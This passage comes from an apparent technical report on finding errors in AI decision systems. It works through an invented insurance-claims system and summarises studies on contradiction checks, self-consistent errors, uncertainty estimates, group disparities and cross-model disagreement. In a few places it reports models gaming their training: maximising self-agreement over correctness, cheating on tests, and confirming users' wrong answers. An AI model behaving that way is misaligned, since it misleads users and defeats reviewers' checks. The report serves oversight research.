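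### What contradiction review catches in the invented system

Suppose staff question the invented system again about each of its 10,000 decisions, using rephrased questions, and flag every decision on which its answers conflict. They flag 800 decisions, of which 200 are wrong and 600 are right.

| | Decisions | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 200 | 25% |
| Not flagged | 9,200 | 300 | 3.3% |

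The checks flag 40% of the wrong decisions and about 6% of the right ones, close to what Zhang and colleagues found (40% and 7%). The staff can review only 400 of the 800 flagged decisions, so they pick them at random. They catch about 100 errors, usually between 88 and 112, while reviewing 400 decisions picked at random from the full set would catch 20. Precision is 25%, the capture rate is 20% and the lift is 5.

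At the end of the month, 400 errors remain, with 100 in flagged decisions that the staff had no time to review and 300 in unflagged decisions. More reviewers would help with the first group but not with the second. With a budget of 800 reviews, the staff would catch all 200 errors in flagged decisions, the most they can catch using this signal. If they then reviewed 400 of the 9,200 unflagged decisions, they would catch about 13 errors, fewer than the 20 they would have caught by reviewing 400 decisions chosen at random from the full set.

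The absence of a flag therefore lowers the chance that a decision is wrong by only a third, from 5% to 3.3%. If an insurer told its customers that an unflagged decision had "passed a consistency check", the statement would be true but should reassure them only mildly.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

A few more rephrasings might expose some of the 300 unflagged errors. Others are self-consistent errors, wrong answers that the model gives every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term and measured how well existing methods find such errors.

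They first record the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next word. If that answer is wrong, they draw 15 more with some randomness (a temperature of 0.5). A second model compares the answers' meanings, as it does for semantic entropy. The error is self-consistent if all 15 answers mean the same as the greedy one, and inconsistent otherwise.

The number of samples affects which errors contradictions catch. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time will give it 15 times in a row in 46% of trials, because 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46. Drawing 100 samples would expose nearly all such cases but take more than six times as much compute.

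Tan and colleagues then built two test sets for each of four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12-billion-parameter model from Mistral. In one set all the wrong answers were self-consistent errors, and in the other all were inconsistent. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones, so that neither gave the trained methods more to learn from. The questions came from SciQ (school science) and TriviaQA (trivia). The researchers tested four kinds of detector:

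- Probability is the average log-probability that the model gave to the words of its answer.
- P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "True" when someone asks it whether its answer is correct.
- Semantic entropy is the spread of meanings across ten sampled answers.
- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recognise wrong answers from the model's internal activity.

The table gives the AUROC of each method, averaged over the four models and two datasets, with the range in brackets.

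| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.56 (0.46–0.63) | 0.75 (0.65–0.86) |
| P(True) | 0.66 (0.53–0.75) | 0.79 (0.67–0.85) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 (0.36–0.54) | 0.88 (0.82–0.92) |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.75 (0.69–0.79) | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) |
| The same, with a second model | 0.83 (0.79–0.88) | 0.92 (0.89–0.95) |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.81 (0.75–0.86) | 0.91 (0.86–0.96) |
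| The same, with a second model | 0.86 (0.81–0.93) | 0.94 (0.89–0.98) |

Semantic entropy is the best of the methods that need no training when the errors are inconsistent, and on self-consistent errors it does slightly worse than guessing. This follows almost directly from the definition. If every wrong answer in the test set has an entropy of zero, no right answer can look safer than the wrong ones. The best the method can do is tie, and any right answer on which the model wavers looks more suspect than all of the errors. The AUROC then equals half the share of right answers with zero entropy, so it can't exceed 0.5. (A few of the measured values do, because the researchers drew fresh samples to compute the entropy.)

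The results for the other methods are more informative, because the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't guarantee that these methods will fail. Probability and P(True) perform much worse on such errors. The probes decline less, but still lose ten to fourteen points on average. A model's internal activity is apparently much the same whether it repeats a falsehood or a fact.

Training a model to predict its own accuracy can also leave it unable to spot errors that it makes consistently. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) describes how Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, learned to predict its accuracy on medical exam questions. Its predictions correlated at 0.81 with its true accuracy, but at 0.94 with how consistently it answered. On questions that it reliably got wrong, it strongly overestimated its chances of being right.

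Tan and colleagues noticed that different models rarely share these errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. They therefore had a second model, the verifier, read the question and the first model's answer, and they trained another probe on the verifier's internal activity. The final score combines the two:

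score = (1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (verifier's probe)

The researchers chose the weight λ by testing values from 0 to 1 on separate data. The verifier processes each answer only once, which takes much less compute than drawing ten samples. In every test the combination was better than the first model's probe at finding self-consistent errors.

The choice of verifier made some difference. For Qwen2.5-7B on the science questions, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter verifier raised it to 0.836 with another Qwen model and 0.845 with a Llama model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama verifier raised it to 0.879. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen verifier, the best λ was 1, so Qwen2.5-7B's own probe added nothing. Unlike a contradiction check, though, these probes all need training answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

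### Do better models make fewer of these errors?

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If this holds in general, contradictions will catch a shrinking share of errors as models improve. Suppose the next version of the invented system makes 100 errors that the checks can flag, down from 200, and still makes the 300 that they can't. Total errors fall from 500 to 400, but the most that contradiction review could catch falls from 40% of them to 25%.

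These models all date from 2024, so they are about two years older than the strongest models of late 2026, and they are much smaller. They also answered directly, while current models usually reason at length first. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested the effect of reasoning on two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Each model answered 1,171 mathematics, science and general questions eight times in each mode, and the study calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question were identical. For example, if a model gives six wrong answers, four "12" and two "15", the chance is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 0.47.

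Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. With the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on one set of mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on graduate-level science questions. But reasoning also made wrong answers rarer. On average, the share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. Agreement between answers became a slightly worse signal overall. With the smaller model, the AUROC of this signal fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on the same mathematics problems and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the science questions.

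Even Althoubi's lower AUROC figures are far above the 0.46 that Tan and colleagues found for semantic entropy on self-consistent errors. But Althoubi's figures cover all errors together, and a signal can rank most errors well while still missing the ones that a model repeats every time.

The most recent models in these error counts are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Zhang and colleagues tested. Across those two, 60% of errors were self-consistent. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Today's best models probably make fewer errors in total, and the trend with model size is a reason to suspect that a larger share of those errors are self-consistent, but none of these studies measured that share.

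### Does making a model consistent remove the errors or only the signal?

A developer who sees a system contradict itself will want to fix it, by prompting the model to reconcile its answers or by training it to be consistent. This helps if it corrects the wrong answers, but if it only makes the answers match, the errors remain and reviewers lose the contradictions that would have flagged them.

Suppose training removes every contradiction in the invented system, so the staff go back to a lottery that catches 4% of the remaining errors. If the training has corrected none of the errors, 480 remain after the month's reviews, compared with 400 when the staff could follow contradictions. If it has corrected all 200 of the errors that used to raise a flag, 288 remain. The training must correct at least 84 errors, after subtracting any new ones it creates, to leave fewer errors than when the staff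 could follow contradictions.

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and replaces its answers with the consistent set that a trader would bet on. The forecaster became more consistent on the rules they applied, but it did not reliably become more accurate, or more consistent on other rules. They warn that a model trained on a consistency measure could learn to satisfy it without forecasting any better. Because consistency on some rules did not reliably carry over to others, a developer can leave some kinds of check out of training, and reviewers may still be able to find errors with them afterwards.

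Yuan and colleagues compared several fixes on a stronger forecaster, GPT-5.1 with web search, using 1,587 questions from a public benchmark. For each question, another model wrote related questions whose probabilities had to be consistent with the original question's probability.

| Fix | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sum rules | Change in violations of order rules |
|---|---|---|---|
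| Move the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Have an untrained language model reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average ten runs of the same question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Train a model to reconcile them | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |

A negative change is an improvement. The first two fixes removed every contradiction, but one barely improved accuracy and the other made it worse. If an organisation applied either fix before running its checks, the checks would find no contradictions, but nearly all of the forecasting error would remain.

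The trained model did much better. It read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts before revising them, and without that reasoning its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. A contradiction can therefore prompt another look at the evidence, which is also how a human reviewer would use it. But the researchers trained the model on the outcomes of past questions as well as on consistency, so we can't attribute the improvement to consistency alone.

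Training can also reward consistency directly. In majority-vote training, a model answers a question many times and is rewarded for answers that match the most common one, whether or not it is right. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that this at first worked about as well as training on correct answers, but that models then began to maximise agreement at the expense of correctness. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B was trained this way on competition mathematics, its answers became consistent much faster than under training on correct answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

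The training can fail completely. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that it helped only models that already specialised in mathematics. Another model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved on science questions at first but collapsed after about 500 steps, as it moved toward giving a single output that guaranteed agreement. Resampling such a model would reveal no disagreement, and so would give no information about which answers are wrong. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which takes the reward from a different view of the data so that the model can't earn it merely by repeating itself.

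There is a good case on the other side. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same mathematics problems, once with majority votes and once with the true answers. On 500 separate test problems, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a single answer by 24 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26 points from true answers. The original model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest test problems. After majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

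The model had not trained on these problems, so the corrections must have come from what it learned on others. Wilson and colleagues explain that each training step combines the effects of hundreds of problems, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Right labels push the model in a common direction, while wrong ones push in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out. When the researchers flipped 30% of the true labels at random, the overall direction didn't change. But when they flipped only 20% using a shared rule based on response length, the cosine similarity with the correct direction fell from 1 to 0.29.

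So majority-vote training should fail where many errors share a cause, such as a widespread misconception. If an insurance system misread one common clause, it could make the same wrong decision in hundreds of files, and the training would probably reinforce the error.

Even in this successful case, the remaining errors became harder to find. The 24-point gain was in the accuracy of single answers, while the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers rose by less than 3 points, compared with 10 points for training on true answers. The model mostly learned to give on the first try the answer it would previously have reached by vote. Its training therefore removed many of the errors that resampling could have exposed and left most of the others. During training, the gap between how often the model agreed with itself and how often it was right grew from 9 to 15 percentage points, while with true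 answers it stayed at 9 or 10. Users of such a model get far fewer wrong answers, but its reviewers can rely less on disagreement to find the ones that remain.

Consistency training also has mixed effects on faults other than factual errors. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven training methods to 108 open models that they had deliberately given a fault. Two of the methods reduced cheating on tests in 80% of runs. But every method worsened sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, more often than it reduced it, with reductions in only 12% to 42% of runs. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary with a question's wording and strengthens those that are stable. Their further tests complicate this explanation, because much of the improvement came from training the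 models on their own outputs without selecting for consistency. If a claims system always sides with a confident claimant, its fault is stable in this sense, so repeating the question won't expose it and consistency training may entrench it.

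## Do contradictions find errors better than the model's own uncertainty?

A contradiction flag splits the invented system's decisions into 800 suspect ones and 9,200 others, but it doesn't rank the decisions within either group. An uncertainty estimate gives each decision its own number. Research on selective prediction studies how to use such numbers to choose which cases a model decides itself and which it passes to a person or another system.

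### When is a doubtful decision worth a review?

C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in papers of 1957 and 1970. A review is worth doing if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

chance of error × cost of a missed error > cost of a review

If a missed error costs as much as 20 reviews, staff should review every decision with more than a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong. This assumes reviewers correct every error they see.

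In the invented system, 5% is also the base rate, so choosing decisions by lottery only breaks even. On average, 400 reviews catch 20 errors, which are worth 400 reviews. Flagged decisions are wrong 25% of the time, so reviewing one prevents harm worth five reviews on average. Unflagged decisions are wrong 3.3% of the time, so reviewing one prevents harm worth less than one review on average. If the staff knew nothing else about the decisions, under Chow's rule they would review all 800 flagged decisions and none of the others.

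But staff have time to review only 400 decisions. They need the decisions ranked from most to least suspect, so they can start at the top and stop when time runs out, but they don't need to know each one's exact chance of error. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that rescaling the confidence scores doesn't improve this ranking if it keeps them in the same order. Gemma 3 1B, a very small open model, got only 25.5% of a set of school science questions right but typically stated a confidence of 80% or more. Rescaling cut the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 0.69 to 0.03. But its AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, stayed at 0.516, where random ordering would give 0.5. The rescaled scores were therefore still almost useless for choosing what to review.

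Researchers usually plot selective prediction as a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides without review, and risk is the share of those cases that it gets wrong. If the confidence scores are any good, risk falls as coverage falls. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) gives these figures for a Qwen model on two sets of medical questions:

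| Coverage | Risk, English | Risk, Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43.9% | 57.0% |
| 80% | 38.6% | 53.7% |
| 60% | 30.8% | 49.3% |
| 40% | 21.7% | 44.3% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 35.4% |

Achieving the impressive English result in the last row requires people to answer four out of five questions. At 80% coverage, reviewing the least confident fifth of the answers would catch about 30% of the errors in English and 25% in Arabic, compared with 20% for a random fifth.

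Staff in the invented system can review only 4% of decisions, so the only point on the curve they can use is 96% coverage. At that point, the error rate among unreviewed decisions is 5% with random selection, 4.2% with contradiction flags and 1.0% with a perfect ranking. Many papers report the area under the whole curve (AURC, where lower is better). Like AUROC, it mostly reflects performance at levels of review that no reviewer could handle.

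### Four ways to estimate a model's doubt

As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Anyone with access to these probabilities can estimate the model's uncertainty by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, or by looking at how widely the probabilities are spread at one point in it. This requires no extra calls to the model, but some providers don't reveal the probabilities.

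Stated confidence needs no special access, because the user asks the model to write a number from 0 to 100 next to its answer.

P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct, takes one extra call. If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "True" and 0.2 to "False" as the next token, P(True) is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

A probe trained on the model's internal activity takes little compute to run, but it requires access to that activity and training examples of answers marked right or wrong.

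Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, compared three of these on Gemma 3 4B, using 1,000 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, and the spread of probabilities at the first token had 0.701. Probes ranged from 0.619 to 0.837, depending on which part of the model they read. (Cacioli also gives 0.999 for self-consistency, but that figure comes from counting how many of ten answers were correct. A reviewer without the answer key can't do that.)

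Stated confidence did badly partly because the model gave its maximum in 97.7% of cases. If the invented system did the same, only 230 of its 10,000 decisions would have lower confidence, and the staff would have to choose their other 170 reviews at random. Stated confidence did little better in Shen's tests of eleven open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Its AUROC never rose above 0.66, and it was close to chance for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Shen also looked for a confidence threshold above which, with 95% certainty, no more than 20% of answers would be wrong, and found one for only three of the 22 combinations of model and test.

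Training can improve a model's stated confidence, but it can also make the model less accurate. Cacioli trained Gemma to state how often its ten sampled answers to a question had been right. The planned version of the experiment failed because a filter had removed nearly all the examples where the model should have stated low confidence. Without the filter, AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model's accuracy fell from 57% to 50%, and nearly every confidence it stated was either 5% or 95%.

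### How well does self-consistency predict correctness?

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined this with an unusually large sample of 265,000 answers. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course each took 25 science and 25 mathematics questions and collected 50 model answers to each question under each of two conditions. The science questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level test with four options per question. The mathematics questions came from AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and the full GPT-4.1.

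For each question, Ding compared the model's self-consistency with whether its most common answer was right. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the rank correlation was positive but never strong, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. It was mostly higher in mathematics, where a model that is guessing seldom gives the same number twice. The table shows some of the science results, and its last column is a rough calculation from the other columns.

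| Model | Correlation | Wrong overall | Questions with 80% agreement or more | Wrong among those | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 | 60% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.35 | 48% | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 0.38 | 42% | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.20 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 65% |

The full model gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than mini. When at least 80% of its answers matched, it was still wrong 48% of the time, only four points below its error rate on all the science questions. Reviewing the 23% of questions with less agreement would have caught about 29% of its errors, hardly more than reviewing a random 23% would. On 28% of the science questions, every participant who ran the full model got a confident wrong answer, so these errors were not due to chance in sampling, though a few of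 the questions may have a faulty answer key.

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and, unlike current models, doesn't reason at length before answering. The participants also didn't record which version they used. Ding therefore reran 48 of the science questions in May 2026 on known versions and again found the full model more consistent than mini (0.89 against 0.82) and equally accurate. A small check on Anthropic's models, with ten answers to each of 48 questions, gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 was more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% of Sonnet's.

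Ding also compared self-consistency with two rivals on 50 science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini.

| Signal | Questions scored | Correlation with being right (95% interval) | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 50 | 0.31 (0.05 to 0.57) | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 39 | 0.21 (−0.10 to 0.49) | 0.30 |
| P(True) | 50 | 0.19 (−0.10 to 0.45) | 0.41 |
| Average of the three rankings | 50 | 0.30 (0.03 to 0.55) | 0.37 |

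No signal was clearly best. Self-consistency has the highest correlation but the worst AURC, and the intervals are so wide that another 50 questions could reverse the order. The good AURC for stated confidence comes from the 39 questions where the model gave a readable number, a favorable subset.

### Resampling is an uncertainty estimate too

Uncertainty estimates and disagreement among resampled answers partly measure the same thing. When a model picks its words at random according to their probabilities, ten samples give a rough estimate of those probabilities. Someone who can read the probabilities directly may not need the samples.

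Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested this on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of two trivia sets. They computed the entropy of the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens at the point where the answer begins. Suppose a model is about to name the month in which a policy lapsed, and assigns probabilities of 0.7 to March, 0.2 to April and 0.1 to May. The entropy is 0.80, the same as ten samples gave for the claim file described earlier, but this measure needs only one answer instead of ten.

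On average, this first-token score had an AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning across ten samples and 0.700 for stated confidence. Its lead over sample agreement was statistically significant in only three of six comparisons, so it is safer to treat the two as equal. Combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 over the first-token score alone, which suggests that the ten extra answers added little information.

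The shortcut suits short factual answers, but it can miss disagreement when the answers begin with the same token. If the model in the example wrote "1 March", "1 April" and "1 May", the score would indicate no uncertainty. Long answers are harder still. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that agreement across samples was the most reliable signal it tested on scientific questions with long answers. One other method multiplied the probabilities of many tokens, which drove its scores towards zero whether the answer was right or wrong.

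Token probabilities and resampling both do much worse on self-consistent errors, as Tan and colleagues found.

### What do logical contradictions add?

Asking related questions can expose a weakness that repeating one question can't. Ding reordered the answer options on 48 science questions and asked GPT-4.1 mini each version 50 times. Its most common answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for the full GPT-4.1. So a model can give the same answer dozens of times and switch to another when the options are reordered. But this doesn't show that the unstable answers were the wrong ones.

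Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, tested more directly whether logical contradictions help to find errors. A model that doesn't know when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born may give 60% confidence to 1980 and also to 1990. Both can't be right, so neither 60% deserves much trust. Their method has the model propose alternatives to its own answer and rate each one separately. It then divides the confidence in the answer by the total:

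adjusted confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ wᵢcᵢ)

Here c₀ is the model's confidence in its answer and cᵢ its confidence in alternative i. The weight wᵢ is low for an alternative that repeats another or doesn't contradict the answer. In the example, the adjusted confidence is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. With ten birth years at 60% each, it would fall to 0.1. The model has to rate each answer separately, because if it sees all the alternatives together, it can use arithmetic to make its numbers add up.

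The full method averages this figure with self-consistency, using five alternatives and five samples. The table gives AUROC values.

| Signal | Four small open models, trivia (average) | GPT-4.1, harder questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash, harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| P(True), adjusted for contradictions | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Self-consistency, ten samples | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
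| Adjusted P(True) and self-consistency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Contradictions improved P(True) in every column. They also improved resampling. On the trivia questions, the combination beat self-consistency by 0.08, and with one of the small models, self-consistency still did worse even with 100 samples. On the harder questions, the gain was only 0.01 to 0.04, and the probability of the answer's tokens, which requires no extra computation, did slightly better than the combination.

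The result depends heavily on access to the models' probabilities. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin used only the numbers the models wrote out, the combination scored 0.61 with GPT-4.1 and 0.70 with Gemini, well below self-consistency alone. An insurer that buys its model through a text-only service could use half its calls to check for contradictions and end up with a worse ranking. The method's gains in calibration were larger and more consistent, but they don't help a team with a fixed number of reviews.

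The benefit also depends on which questions the tester asks. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026) edited figures and checked whether models' answers about them changed as they should. Combining signals raised the AUROC from 0.788 to 0.906. But the edits exposed 92% of the errors that shifted or rescaled a value and only 30% of those that mixed up one item with another. In 28 of 97 cases, none of the edits exposed anything.

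Contradictions can also point to hard questions that the model got right. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured the difficulty of mathematics problems by how many of a group of open models failed them. Inconsistency under rewording correlated with difficulty at about 0.54, compared with 0.25 for average token entropy. Among problems that the tested model had solved, the correlation for inconsistency was still 0.49. In one case, Qwen3-8B solved a problem, but on seven altered versions it gave the right answer twice, the same wrong answer three times and no readable answer twice.

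### Combining the signals

Another way to improve on P(True) is to train a model to judge answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a selector to judge whether Qwen3-14B's answers were right, using 8,000 answers graded by software. On trivia questions, using the selector raised the share the system answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate on those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Rescaling P(True) with the same 8,000 grades didn't help, so the selector must have learned something about the answers that P(True) doesn't measure.

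Terven and colleagues set the system's confidence thresholds on one set of questions. With those thresholds, it scored worse on a second set than it would have by refusing to answer anything. The selector's ranking was still better than P(True)'s on the second set, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648. A team with a fixed review budget needs only the ranking, so it could still have benefited.

For models that reason at length, a combination that takes less compute also works. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) combined stated confidence with agreement between just two samples. On science and technology questions, this raised the AUROC from 0.738 for one stated confidence to 0.802, which was better than eight samples of either signal alone. Combining signals doesn't always help. *B-CARE* (2026) compared two ways of ranking errors in judgments about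 a text's stance. Reviewing the top 20% of each ranking caught partly different errors, but catching both sets can take up to twice as many reviews. Averaging the two rankings didn't reliably beat the better one.

Banerjee and colleagues combine uncertainty and instability into a score for yes-or-no decisions, and send cases with low scores to a person. They train one model several times from different random starts and average the probabilities that the copies give. The score is the distance of this average from 0.5, minus the average change in each copy's probability when the input changes slightly. Suppose three copies give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 that a claim is valid. Their average is 0.8, which is 0.3 from 0.5. If small changes to the input move the probabilities by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.25. If they move them by 0.2, the score is 0.1.

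On a test of whether two sentences mean the same, a single copy left about 40% of its errors unreviewed, three copies left about 25%, and the full set of 100 left about 15%. All three caught most of their errors, but the rules allowed the full set to send about a third of all cases to review, which is about twice its 17% error rate. The experiment varied the number of copies but not the parts of the score, so it doesn't show how many errors were found because of the instability term.

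A calculation for the invented system shows how good an uncertainty estimate has to be to beat contradictions. Staff who review 400 of the 800 flagged decisions at random catch about 100 errors. If the uncertainty scores of right and wrong decisions form two bell curves of equal width, the same 400 reviews catch these numbers:

| AUROC of the uncertainty estimate | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71 |
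| 0.77 | about 100 |
| 0.80 | 121 |
| 0.85 | 157 |

On this assumption, contradictions would usually find errors better than stated confidence, but not as well as a good token-based score or a trained probe. Most of the AUROC values above come from tests with error rates far above 5%, so an insurer would have to measure its own AUROC.

The staff could also use both signals, reviewing the 400 decisions with the highest uncertainty among the 800 flagged for contradictions. If the uncertainty estimate's AUROC among the flagged decisions were 0.70, they would catch about 143 errors, twice as many as with the estimate alone. But the AUROC would probably be lower among the flagged decisions than among all decisions, because the two signals overlap. At 0.60, they would catch about 121 errors.

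### Whose errors does the review miss?

A signal that works well on average can work badly for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested selective prediction, in which a model abstains on the cases it is least sure of, on five sets of images and texts. Average accuracy rose in all five as the models abstained more. On a task that compared pairs of sentences, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. On photographs labeled by hair color, accuracy for the worst group fell, because within that group the model was most confident when it was wrong.

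This happened because the models had learned shortcuts. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model that reads X-rays can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then tends to miss the fluid in patients without a tube, who may not have been treated yet. The model is confident in its predictions for these patients, so reviewing only its uncertain cases would miss them.

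Language can have a similar effect. In the medical table above, confidence was a much better guide in English than in Arabic, although the two sets contained different questions. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026) tested Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities, on regional languages of Indonesia. Jev was less accurate in these languages than in Indonesian, but its confidence fell by roughly as much, so its probabilities were about as well calibrated. However, they separated right answers from wrong ones less well in all three tests, so each review would have removed fewer errors.

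Suppose 2,000 of the invented system's 10,000 claims are in a minority language, and they contain 200 of the 500 errors. The staff catch 80 of the 300 errors in the majority language and 20 of the 200 in the minority language. The error rate falls from 3.75% to 2.75% for the majority language and from 10% to 9% for the minority language. Both groups benefit, but a minority-language claimant used to be 2.7 times as likely as a majority-language claimant to get a wrong decision and is now 3.3 times as likely.

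Some groups' cases can also go to review more often than others', which may mean a long wait. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that models tend to be least certain about under-represented groups. Setting a separate limit on each group's error rate doesn't solve this. As *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges, a group with more errors will then get fewer automatic answers. But the gap isn't inevitable. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predict how students will do on mathematics questions deferred about 20% of cases. The rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender, though it rose with age, probably because older students get harder questions.

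Jones and colleagues had some success with a remedy, which was to train models to be about equally accurate for every group. Letting these models abstain on doubtful cases then improved accuracy for all the groups. This training requires developers to know who belongs to which group, and often they don't.

These studies tested confidence scores, not contradiction flags. But a system that is confidently wrong about a group will probably give the same answer when someone rephrases the question, so contradiction flags may well miss the same people.

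## Does disagreement between different models find more errors?

Contradictions and uncertainty estimates both come from the model that made the decision, so both can fail when that model is confidently wrong. Suppose an insurer's model has learned to treat a burst pipe as a flood, which the policy excludes. It will refuse these claims on every run and with high confidence, however staff phrase the question. A model from another company, trained on different data, may not make the same mistake. If it would approve the claim, the two decisions conflict, and a reviewer has a reason to check a refusal that otherwise looked safe.

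A second model can reveal an error only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B shared fewer than a tenth of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors, but other studies have found much more overlap.

### Reading one model's answer with another

The cheapest way to compare two models is to have the second read the first one's answer instead of writing its own. As it reads, it assigns a probability to each token, and a low probability means that it expected something else. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, combine these probabilities into a score called cross-model perplexity:

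CMP = exp( −(1/T) × Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Here x is the question, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the first model's answer, and p is the probability the second model gives each token after reading everything before it. Suppose the first model writes that a policy lapsed on "1 March", which is two tokens. If the second model gives each token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If it gives 0.5 to "1" but only 0.02 to "March", the perplexity is 10, and the answer moves up the review queue.

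Gorbett and Jana also tested cross-model entropy, which measures how uncertain the second model's predictions are at each position, regardless of the token the first model produced there. They used seven open models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, in 14 or 15 pairs per task. The table gives the mean AUROC for both scores and for the first model's own entropy.

| Task | First model's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
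|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.595 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| Trivia, with a passage to read | 0.732 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| Trivia, from memory | 0.779 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| School mathematics | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

Cross-model perplexity beat the first model's own entropy in 12 of the 15 MMLU pairs, but on trivia it did worse on average. The worst case was Qwen2.5 7B scoring Mistral 7B's answers to trivia questions that came with a passage. Cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy had 0.85. The two models were about equally accurate on these questions, and Gorbett and Jana suggest that the models had similar gaps in their knowledge. The score also penalizes a right answer if the second model would have worded it differently.

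The MMLU average includes pairs in which a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters evaluates the answers of a far smaller one. In the six pairs of similar size, cross-model perplexity still scored higher than the first model's own entropy, at 0.74 against 0.64. But all of that lead came from two pairs in which OLMo 7B generated the answers, and OLMo's own entropy was no better than chance. In the other four pairs, the first model's own entropy was slightly ahead, at 0.70 against 0.69. An insurer should therefore check how well its first model's own signal detects errors before paying for a second model.

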